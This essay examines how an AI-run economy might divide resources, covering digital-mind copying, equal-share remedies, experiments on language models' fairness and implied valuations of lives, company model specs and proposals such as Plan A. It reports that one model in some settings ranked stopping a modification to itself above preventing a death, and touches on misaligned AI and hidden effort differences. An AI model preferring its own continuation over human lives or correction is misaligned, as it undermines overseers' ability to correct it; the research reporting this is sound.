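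That addition is hard to answer on Dworkin's terms, because Mira doesn't control the price of what she loves. Energy is expensive partly because Tomas wants it too. A defender of Dworkin can say that the price measures what other people give up, and that Mira has no right to have their wants ignored. That seems right, but it doesn't show that she deserves to be the one whose favourite thing is expensive.

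Cohen's view works best for wants with a limit. The community can buy Paul a camera, and he will then be about as well off as Fred. But if Mira's wish is unbounded, no amount of energy can fulfill it, so an AI could never fully compensate her. It would need some limit on compensation, and the idea of unchosen disadvantage doesn't provide one.

A superintelligence could also make tastes much more a matter of choice by offering everyone a safe way to change what they enjoy. Paul, for example, could learn to love fishing. Dworkin's test would then be easy to apply, because anyone who declined would show that she endorsed her existing taste. But Cohen could ask why Paul should have to change who he is when Fred doesn't.

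### Beings that gain more than people do

C is a mild version of the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He objected that if such a being existed, maximising total utility would require us all to be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Such beings long seemed too far-fetched to matter, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI could make them real. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They assume that digital minds can matter morally for their own sake, and they identify nine ways such minds could become super-beneficiaries.

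Software can copy itself quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and each might need far fewer resources to live well. In one illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. With enough hardware, a digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than a human. At first, the extra years it experienced would grow almost in proportion to the resources it used for speed, so its utility function would closely resemble C's.

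Two more routes involve pleasure. Human pleasures fade through boredom and satiety, but a designer could create minds without those limits. A designer might also create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much, so selection for extreme pain was stronger than selection for extreme pleasure. Engineered minds could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or stronger.

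People who measure well-being by satisfied preferences have to consider minds whose preferences take very few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. An AI that maximised the sum of satisfied preferences could greatly increase that sum by creating trillions of such minds and pressing their buttons. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, but a designer could give a digital mind ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and use few resources to satisfy them in virtual reality.

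Minds with superhumanly strong preferences are harder to define, since a person's choices don't determine the scale of her utility. Methods that give everyone equal say, such as equalising the variance of their utilities, would mostly prevent such minds from dominating. But they could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person, and they leave out the emotions we use to judge how much someone cares.

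Other people think a good life consists partly of things like knowledge, friendship and virtue. Digital minds might have more of all of these, for example by keeping more deep friendships for far longer. Finally, the size of minds could affect how much well-being a given amount of resources produces. If well-being grows faster than resource use as minds get larger, a few giant minds would produce the most well-being, but if it grows more slowly, huge numbers of tiny minds would. Minds of human size are unlikely to be the most efficient.

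Two of these routes, copying and low running costs, follow from how computers already work. Bliss beyond the human range is much more speculative, since nobody knows whether it is possible. But the sum rule fails if even one route works. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to hand over everything and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful.

The other rules limit how much a single super-beneficiary receives, as they did when C gained ten times as much from each unit. They protect much less against a large number of claimants. If a government pays an equal basic income and digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans, a fast-growing population of them will push the payment below what a human body needs. If it pays according to benefit instead, most of the money goes to those who live most cheaply.

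### How humans and super-beneficiaries might share

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could give both sides nearly everything they want. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the best outcome. They suggest that for an ordinary human it may be more than 90% as good as humans having everything.

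Even 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each living person 4.6 trillion watts, nearly a quarter of what all humanity uses today. Whether that is 90% as good as an equal share of the Sun's entire output depends on the person's utility function. Someone with capped wants loses nothing. For someone with logarithmic utility, the smaller share provides about 70% of the improvement over today that the larger one would. If humanity were dividing all the galaxies within reach, the figure would be about 88%. Someone with linear utility would get only 0.01% of what she wanted, so people with unbounded wishes would have the most reason to reject the deal.

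In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum shares for humans, from most to least plausible: everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity together should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A quadrillionth of the starlight within reach is the output of about 100,000 Suns, and giving that much to everyone alive would use less than 0.001% of the total.

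Such a split is much easier to describe than to maintain once one side is far more numerous and capable, so a simple promise might not last. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who pass that wish on to the minds they design.

Many people would object to engineering a child to accept her parents' privileges. Shulman and Bostrom reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some motivations, since there may be no natural default, and that a well-designed mind need not have hidden desires that its design suppresses. These points are reasonable, but people could also use them to excuse a great deal. In the later paper, they add that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, and that copying one unusually compliant mind could produce an enormous exploited underclass.

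### What copying does to equal shares

Copying existing minds is enough to overwhelm a rule that gives every person an equal share. Suppose an AI divides the Sun's output equally among 8.2 billion people, and Tomas makes a million digital copies of himself. If each copy counts as a person, Tomas and his copies together receive about a million times as much as he did before, while everybody else's share falls by only about 0.01%. If they all keep copying themselves, 33 doublings from the original Tomas produce about as many people as are alive today, and the group then has about half of the Sun's output. After 40 doublings, it has more than 99%. At about 82 doublings, an equal share drops below the 100 watts that a human body runs on, though digital minds that use 20 watts each could keep doubling a little longer.

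Tomas himself gains nothing from this unless the copies share with him or he cares about them as he cares about himself. Both may well be true of exact copies. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a post from 2026, proposes giving each person the rights to one nine-billionth of the Sun's output and making companies with large solar farms pay rent to the owners. The post describes how someone could cheat by running a million copies of herself, having them trade in the new, smaller slices of sunlight, and then putting all but one into storage.

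People can also exploit most of the other rules by copying themselves. The table shows what happens in the three-person example if C makes one copy of herself. Under equal quantities, A's unused units go to the others.

| Rule | C alone | C and her copy together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 12 |
| Equal quantities | 5 | 6.7 |
| Product | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Leximin | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Under the product rule, C and her copy together get exactly what C could have got alone by falsely claiming a utility of x², because two people who each have half of x contribute x²/4 to the product. The difference is that the claim to a second share is now true. Only the sum rule gives her nothing extra for making a copy, because it had already given her everything.

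The AI could refuse to count the copy as a separate person. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is someone new or the same person running twice. But the refusal becomes less convincing as the two live different lives. After a century apart, C and her copy may have different friends, different plans and no wish to share anything.

### Four remedies and what they do to the newcomer

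An AI could give one share to each lineage, divide everything once among the people alive on a certain date, limit reproduction, or make whoever creates a mind provide for it. Suppose again that it has divided the Sun's output equally, giving each person about 46 million billion watts, and that Tomas wants a million copies of himself.

| Remedy | What each newcomer gets | What it costs others |
|---|---|---|
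| None | a full equal share | 0.01% of their shares |
| One share per lineage | 46 billion watts | nothing |
| Shares fixed at a date | only what someone gives them | nothing |
| A limit of one copy each | a full share for one; the rest never exist | almost nothing, if only Tomas copies |
| Maker must provide a million watts | a million watts | nothing; Tomas gives up 0.002% of his share |

Sharing by lineage removes the reward for copying, because Tomas's line receives the same amount however large it grows. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections, in which someone who duplicates herself shares her vote with the duplicates. A new copy with few siblings does very well, but if the line kept doubling, its members would run short of energy after about 51 doublings because of decisions that others made. The AI would also have to define a lineage, which is hard because children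 have two parents and a mind that a company designs from scratch has none. Tomas might also alter each copy just enough to claim that it founded a new line.

Fixing the shares on a set date is simpler and protects everyone on the list from dilution, but it is much harder on everyone else. A baby born a day too late would have no right to a share, while a neighbour one day older would own part of a star. People would also rush to copy themselves before the deadline. Reserving some resources for later dates would let newcomers in, but each new date would give people another reason to copy themselves.

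Of the four remedies, only limits on reproduction can give every permitted newcomer the same share as everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman think any universal safety net will need such limits soon after digital minds can reproduce. They argue that we would want the same rule for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict it, so the restriction need not express contempt for digital minds. Enforcing it would require inspecting any computer that could house a mind, including private ones. They suggest using digital inspectors that report crimes and forget everything else they saw.

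A population limited by a quota would still have to grow slowly, because growth at any fixed percentage a year would eventually outpace an economy whose expansion is limited by the speed of light. Even a generous quota would therefore have to become stricter eventually.

Requiring makers to provide for each person they create leaves people freer. Yudkowsky suggested this in 2001, and Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Nobody would start life destitute, and strangers would not have to support the newcomers. But if the minimum were a million watts each, Tomas could provide for about 46 billion copies. A copy who received only the minimum could not create anyone without falling below it, so people's ability to have descendants would depend on how much their makers chose to give them.

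The minimum also has to suit the mind that receives it. Tomas could meet any standard based on satisfaction by creating people who wanted almost nothing and were happy to give him back their million watts. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of having been created, but that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. It would be harder to abuse a minimum that was set in watts and that the newcomer couldn't give back until she had lived independently for some time.

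The minimum and the limits on reproduction can work together. A quota could keep numbers down, and the bond would protect each mind created within it. The difficult case is someone who creates minds illegally. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI or a government might have to restrict the political power of copies made this way, even though they have the same moral status as anyone else, because full rights would reward their maker. This punishes the copies for how they came into existence. A less harsh rule for resources would take the new minds' shares from their maker and make up any shortfall from the common stock. Tomas would lose by copying himself illegally, and his copies would still have enough to live on.

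## Do today's AI systems treat people as equals?

Today's AI systems don't consistently treat people as equals. Language models often divide goods in ways that look fair, but the fairness criterion they meet can change with the wording of the problem. In some tests, their choices also imply that people from one country matter more than people from another. Nobody has tested an AI that controls an economy, so the evidence comes from small puzzles, forced choices and companies' descriptions of how their models should behave.

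### Dividing goods among a few people

Hosseini and Khanna gave four language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) ten division problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had earlier put to people. Each problem involved a few people and three to six objects, and some included money. Every model answered every problem 100 times.

In one problem, three people, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, share three objects and five units of money. The table shows how much each object is worth to each person.

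| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carla | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets object 1, Ben object 2 and Carla object 3, they receive 45, 40 and 45. Giving Ben the money brings him to 45, so all three are equally well off. About 55% of the human participants chose this division. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

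Carla might still complain, because Ana's object is worth 50 to her. If the money goes to Carla instead of Ben, she has 50 too, and the division is envy-free. About 13% of people chose this division, and Gemini chose it in 4% of its answers. An AI that maximised the total would give Carla both object 1 and object 3, leaving Ana with the money at most.

Across all ten problems, people often chose to make everyone equally well off even when the division had no other merit, but the models rarely did. The models mostly chose Pareto efficient divisions, and many of their divisions were also envy-free. 51% of Claude's answers were envy-free, compared with 44% of people's.

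One reason, judging from the models' explanations, may be that they often handed out objects one at a time to people who valued them highly. This can produce an envy-free division or a high total value, but it seldom makes everyone equally well off. The models also made mistakes in comparing numbers and applying definitions, so they may have missed equal divisions through lack of skill.

In a simpler task, Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five divisions and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% of its answers to four of them. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2% of the time, so the difficulty of constructing a division can't explain their results. GPT-4o and Claude did better with the menu only if people were right to favour equality.

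Telling a model to care about equality did not help much. With that instruction, GPT-4o minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did. The answers also changed with the order of the people or goods in the prompt. That is a more basic failure, because an AI that gives Ana a different share when her name comes last fails even the requirement of anonymity.

### Judging one's own share

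In a newer experiment, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put the models in the position of one of four pirates receiving a share of ten pieces of treasure. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model and its share is worth $73, which is more than a quarter. Some questions ask whether the model finds its share acceptable, and others whether it wants to swap with another pirate.

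The study gave each model the same questions, in the same order, that 150 people had answered. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, agreed with the matching person 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Phi-4, a much smaller model, agreed 67% of the time, and the very large DeepSeek-R1 only 55%. People disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched all of them. Models agreed with people most often when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

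The models were stricter than people. They usually accepted envy-free shares but were much less willing to accept shares that met only a weaker standard, such as being envy-free once one item is removed from the other pirate's pile. They also almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but leave them worse off, whereas people sometimes did.

This could matter if an AI had to predict which divisions people would accept. But Han and colleagues asked the models for their own answers, and a model might do better if asked to predict a particular person's answers. Training on the human answers helped only superficially. Two models learned mostly to give the most common response, which would poorly represent people who disagree with the majority.

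### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Researchers tested other AI systems in this way before language models. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

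The researchers first trained the AI on simulated players modelled on real ones. Real people then played under the AI's rule and under a rule designed by humans, and a majority voted for the AI's. That rule took account of how much money each player started with, so a poor player who contributed most of her money did well. Players who kept their money received little.

In later work, Koster and colleagues trained an AI to manage a shared resource that would run out if too few players gave something back. Its goal was to maximise the players' total return. It gave out more when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much. The players ended up with roughly equal gains, even though equality wasn't part of the AI's goal. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that imitated the AI's, and players preferred it to the AI's.

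These experiments show that an AI can find a rule that people accept even if no one tells it what is fair. But both rules worked by rewarding people who contributed. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would have little to contribute, and an AI couldn't use contributions to decide who should get the output of a star.

### Exchange rates between lives

A language model asked whether a Japanese life is worth more than an American one will probably answer no. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences indirectly, by making models choose between pairs of outcomes. It examined whether the choices fitted a consistent utility function and, if so, what that function implied about the value of different people's lives.

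A model might have to choose, for example, between curing a certain number of people from one country and curing a different number from another. It could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because some models tend to pick the same letter when they are indifferent. They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, chosen to fit the model's answers. The formula for the probability that it prefers x to y is

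P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal. For GPT-4o, the fitted scores correctly predicted 92% of choices that the researchers had held back. The same method applied to random answers was right about half the time.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

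Here N is the number of people, a measures how much the score rises with N, and b measures how highly the model scores people from that country. The exchange rate is the number of people from one country who receive the same score as one person from another. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Of the eleven nationalities compared, Nigerians ranked highest and Americans lowest.

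The ranking of outcomes stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, changed the labels or added unrelated software code, so it was not just noise. But the size of an exchange rate is harder to interpret, because the formula can turn a small preference into a large ratio. Suppose b is 0.46 higher for one country than for another. One life from the first country is then worth 1.6 lives from the second if a is 1 for both, and ten if a is 0.2. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people can therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one nationality.

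The results also depend on how the question is worded. The original version asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, without clearly saying that choosing one outcome meant giving up the other. When a critic made this trade-off explicit, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the paper's co-authors has said that exchange rates move much closer to one-to-one when models can reason before answering. An AI dividing an economy would presumably have time to reason, so answers given without reasoning might be a poor guide to what it would do.

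### Do newer models show the same pattern?

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) repeated the test on models available in October 2025 and found no common ranking of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a pattern similar to GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued its highest-ranked nationality only 33% more than its lowest-ranked. GPT-5 treated nationalities almost equally when the outcomes were deaths.

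The differences between racial groups were larger. When the outcome was a cure for a terminal illness, GPT-5's choices implied that a white person's life was worth a twentieth of anyone else's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results. But when the outcome was extra years of healthy life, Gemini's choices implied that white people's years were worth about half as much as other people's. These results need more caution than the others, because the post has an obvious political slant and its author couldn't afford to test models with reasoning or to use every measure on every model. But the ratio changes too much between measures to reflect a single settled judgement about what people are worth.

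*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether such values are stable. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or while answering the question directly. In each case, the model could reason before it chose.

The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed across the five settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes did. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The value of a life in money nearly doubled from one setting to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a modification to the AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

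Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing one score by another, so a score near zero can produce a huge ratio. This affects the median less than the most extreme cases, some of which shifted more than a hundredfold. Even so, an AI that gives everyone equal weight should value two lives equally whether it is writing an essay or a news article, and a test in one setting can't establish that it does.

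These preferences don't necessarily affect everything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models made consistent choices between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. They then asked the models to write essays, funding proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

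The models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly, although they should have if their preferences motivated them. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work written for the higher-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since they preferred the work that models wrote after being told to make a strong effort 77% of the time.

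This is reassuring if the worry is that an AI secretly works harder for some people than for others, but less so for allocation, where the task is to choose between people. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict the advice they gave about donations. Giving that advice is closer to dividing resources than writing an essay for a prize is.

### How much can small experiments tell us?

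A small experiment can be enough to prove that an AI breaks a rule such as anonymity, but success in one proves much less, because the AI may behave differently when the problem, the stakes or the people change.

Even repeating a test many times can miss a small bias. Suppose an AI should choose between Mira and Tomas as if by tossing a fair coin, but it favours Tomas 51% of the time. In 100 trials, chance alone would typically move the result by about five percentage points, enough to hide the one-point bias. Testers would need about 10,000 trials to have a reasonable chance of noticing it. An AI that made billions of such decisions could shift a great deal of wealth before anyone noticed the bias in a small sample.

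Most of the division problems also leave out the hard part of the real one, which is comparing how much different people gain. When the experimenters state that object 1 is worth 45 to Ana and object 3 is worth 45 to Carla, they have already put the two people on a common scale. An AI in charge of an economy would have to find that scale or use a rule that doesn't need one. The models' envy-free answers therefore have some merit, because an AI can check for envy without knowing whether Ana gains more than Carla.

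The people in these puzzles don't lie about what they want, copy themselves or produce anything. The puzzles also don't combine wants that a small amount satisfies completely with wishes that never end. Many human participants chose equal well-being, which required an inefficient division in all but one of the ten problems. The loss was small when a few objects were at stake, but in the three-person example it came to more than half of the twelve units. People who favour equality in a puzzle might not want an AI to destroy most of a star to achieve it.

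A superintelligence would be much less likely than the models of 2024 to make arithmetic mistakes or overlook a possible way to divide resources. Its failures would more likely come from its goals. Current experiments can help researchers develop tests for flawed goals, but today's models' scores are weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would behave.

### Who can give instructions, and whose interests count?

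Companies also write down how they want their models to treat people. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the late 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines that developers or users may change come last.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar "principal hierarchy". Anthropic generally receives the most trust, then the businesses that deploy its model, Claude, and then users. The order isn't absolute. A business can limit what Claude helps users with, but it can't direct Claude to work against them. For example, Claude should still tell users when it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere.

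Suppose Mira's company restricts its AI model to questions about her products. Tomas, a customer, can't lift the restriction. He has less authority than Mira, but his well-being need not count for less. Similarly, a nurse follows instructions from a doctor, while an unconscious patient can't give any, but the patient's life matters as much as the doctor's. Equal authority wouldn't guarantee equal consideration either, since two of three people with equal votes could vote to leave the third with nothing.

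The Model Spec tells models to apply the same principles to similar requests, and Anthropic's constitution includes fairness and equality among the values Claude should weigh. The constitution also lets Claude work harder for one person than for another. For example, Claude can negotiate for one person while being honest and considerate towards the other, without representing the other's interests. That seems reasonable when both sides can have a representative, but it would be much less reasonable if a single AI decided what both of them received.

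Unequal authority can also lead to unequal shares. If Mira may tell the AI how to divide a star and Tomas may not, she can take most of it, even if the AI cares about them equally. Preventing this would require a limit on which instructions the AI will follow. Anthropic's constitution sets such a limit by forbidding Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. This could stop Mira from taking over the whole economy, but it doesn't determine how much of a star she and Tomas should each get. Neither document contains a rule for that, so somebody would have to supply one or let the AI choose.

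## What plans for sharing out such an economy have been proposed?

An AI with no rule for dividing a star would most likely fall back on existing law, under which people keep what they own and can buy whatever others agree to sell. Since 2021, AI companies, economists and bloggers have published plans to change the distribution that would result. The plans differ on what to share, who should receive it, whether people may sell their share, and who would enforce the result.

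### Inherited wealth after AGI

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Phil Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel describe what would happen by default. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that without redistribution, wealth becomes ever more unequal because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when machines still needed workers, but would be right about a future in which AI and robots replaced workers completely. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to whichever of their heirs saved most and invested best.

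An equal division of wealth wouldn't stay equal for long if people could save and leave their savings to their children. Suppose Mira and Tomas start with equal wealth, have no wages, and both earn a 20% return each year. Mira reinvests everything, while Tomas spends half of what he earns. Her wealth grows by 20% a year and his by 10%, so after 50 years she is about 78 times as rich. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to adopt together, since owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever the tax is lowest.

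The blogger No Set Gauge reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth freezes. In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander imagines a year in which investments grow a thousandfold. Someone who invests $25,000 of her basic income ends the year with $25 million, while someone who began with $1 billion has $1 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as much.

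Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed. One is that large families break up fortunes, though he concedes that some heirs would keep theirs whole. A better reason is that voters who tolerate great wealth while the economy depends on investors and entrepreneurs may tax immortal plutocrats who do nothing more heavily. If taxes pushed the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes would shrink relative to the economy until they no longer mattered. He finds this pretty likely, but it requires that voters still have power over the people they want to tax.

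He also points out that people alive now, rich or poor, could invest for a thousand years before someone born in the year 3000 received her first payment. If 8 billion people from our time shared the galaxy with 92 billion descendants, even the poorest of the 8 billion could be vastly richer than any descendant living on a basic income. Any plan that gives equal shares only to those alive at the start has this problem.

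### Would anyone honour a claim to a galaxy?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that *Capital in the 22nd Century* takes for granted that people would stay in control of AIs more capable than themselves and that human property rights would survive. If either assumption is wrong, differences in how much people save would hardly matter.

Simon Lermen is more scornful. In *On Owning Galaxies*, he attributes the expectation of exchanging OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". History partly supports him. A share certificate is a promise that a court will enforce, and new rulers have often broken the promises of old ones. In 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in Russia without compensation, which made the landowners' deeds worthless.

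A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argued that the survival of property rights is one of several possible outcomes. In the commenter's view, if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, nobody gets anything. If it is aligned with what is morally good, it might redistribute all wealth, but aligning an AI this way is very hard, and companies have no reason to try. The commenter also saw a strong possibility that AIs would keep following a specification in the spirit the company intended, so old property rights would survive if the specification protected them.

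This seems the right way to look at the dispute, because the AI's respect for property or for equal status would come from whoever wrote its instructions. Alexander notes that companies and governments always have an interest in telling an AI to obey them. He suggests that the White House write to AI companies now and ask them to put the government first in any conflict, since the request would be easy to grant today and might have enormous consequences later. That would help if the government remained democratic but would be disastrous if it didn't.

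A rule of equal status has the same weakness. The people able to adopt it could take more than an equal share without it, and once they adopt it, someone must be strong enough to hold them to it.

### Funds that pay everyone a dividend

OpenAI's structure once included a form of redistribution. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit went to a non-profit. If the company had come to earn most of the world's income, nearly all of it would have gone to the non-profit. Alexander guesses that the plan was to pay it out as a basic income, and considers the arrangement about as responsible as an AI company can get. OpenAI has since dropped the cap. Unless someone else can enforce such a promise, a company can abandon it once it becomes inconvenient.

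Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a public version in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). His American Equity Fund would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5% of its value, payable in dollars. Every adult citizen would get an annual payment in dollars and shares. He estimated that this payment would reach about $13,500 per person within ten years, or more if AI sped up growth.

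Because companies would pay in shares, ownership would gradually change hands. At 2.5% a year, the original owners would have less than half of each company after 28 years. Altman wanted citizens to be free to spend their payments as they liked, but not to sell or borrow against future payments. Otherwise, he argued, the fund wouldn't distribute wealth fairly over time.

In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth from AI. The company also reportedly offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in itself, according to an investor news item on Webull, a share-trading platform. Altman's original tax would have collected the same share of a company in two years.

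Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI, with shareholders from many countries, protection against expropriation, and a government framework for safety. This would spread ownership more widely than if a few founders held everything. But people generally get shares by investing, which a family with no savings can't do. The plan also depends on property rights that Lermen expects to disappear.

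One proposal is to split the Sun equally by giving each person a nine-billionth of its output, which they could rent out. This shares out a resource instead of the companies that use it. A fund of company shares could become worthless if an AI reorganised the economy so that companies no longer mattered, but someone would still want the sunlight. However, a slice of the Sun would earn its owner nothing until somebody built collectors in space and a court, an army or an AI made the builder pay rent.

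### The citizen's dividend in Plan A

The most detailed plan so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. It describes a world that adopts their preferred policy, Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and inspectors from each country check the other's data centres. AIs that match the best human experts arrive during the 2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A without predicting that it will be adopted, but presents the effects it describes as predictions of what would happen if it were.

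In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander summarises a plan he wrote a small part of. In its scenario, expert-level AIs can soon do most office jobs, and the economy sometimes more than doubles within a year. Congress responds with a "citizen's dividend", which rises with the country's output of computing power because most other goods become extremely cheap. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

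The item on Webull gives somewhat different figures of $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. In its account, the American government charges for permits to run computers and robots and pays most of the proceeds to American adults. It pays about 4 billion adults elsewhere much less, an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. China is left out because it has its own AI boom.

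On those figures, an American adult would receive a hundred times as much as an adult in Nigeria or Peru in 2035. If the same money were shared equally among all of them, each would get about $73,000. The dividend is equal only among citizens of the same country, and Peru's place in the scheme reflects how little it could do to stop the two powers that control the AI. Still, someone in Lima might be delighted to get $10,000 a year from a foreign government that owed her nothing under any present law.

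Under Plan A, governments also hand AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer once researchers are certain that the AIs share human aims. Elected and unelected leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. If this worked, it would largely solve the enforcement problem, because a president couldn't use the weapons to cancel everyone's dividend by force, though he could still cancel it by changing the law.

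### How Plan A would share out the galaxies

The authors put their plan for dividing space in an Epilogue and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. Alexander explains that they worried about how policymakers in Washington would react to a discussion of which kind of auction to use for galaxies.

According to readers of the Epilogue, negotiators with superintelligent advisers agree on a treaty that gives everyone a claim to roughly one ten-billionth of the resources within reach. People can trade these claims, including for property on Earth. Slavery and torture are forbidden everywhere, though the supplement partly leaves future AIs to decide what those words should cover when the victims might be digital minds. The Epilogue also mentions reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. That would encourage people to act altruistically for show, much as Tomas could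 spend his evenings on simulations to impress an AI watching him.

These details are tentative. One of the authors has said that the Epilogue is there to make the idea concrete, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs, provided the AIs are competent at philosophy. He agreed with a critic that such competence may be very hard to achieve and won't necessarily come with superintelligence.

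The table compares the main plans.

| Plan | What people share | Who receives it | Can they sell it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's equity fund | Company shares and a land tax | American adults | Yes, but not future payments | The US government |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shares in AGI companies | Whoever invests | Yes | Governments and treaties |
| Equal slices of sunlight | The Sun's output | Everyone | They can rent it out | Whoever can make solar companies pay |
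| Plan A, dividend | Fees for computers and robots | American adults, with far less for adults abroad | They receive money | The US government |
| Plan A, space | Claims on stars and galaxies | Everyone | Yes, perhaps after a wait | AIs, under a treaty |

### What happens if people can sell their galaxies

Plan A starts everyone off with a similar claim on space, but critics object that letting people sell their claims freely would soon undo this. Rich people would buy galaxies with the wealth they had before AGI, and ownership of the cosmos would come to resemble ownership of stocks and houses in the 2030s. The Epilogue accepts a permanent underclass because even its members would be rich by today's standards. The critics don't, mainly because unequal shares of energy would eventually mean unequal lifespans.

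Their historical parallel is Russia, where from 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry. The parallel is good but not exact, because many Russians sold during an economic collapse with little idea of what their vouchers were worth, and some of the largest fortunes came from later auctions that insiders rigged. Under Plan A, a seller could ask a superintelligent adviser for a fair price.

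The world's total wealth is about $500 trillion. If its owners spent all of it on the 20 billion galaxies within reach, a galaxy would cost $25,000 on average, and one person's 2.4 galaxies would sell for $60,000. If they spent only 1% of it, 2.4 galaxies would sell for $600, and the buyers would own everything beyond the Milky Way while keeping 99% of their wealth. At that price, some future government would probably declare the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes.

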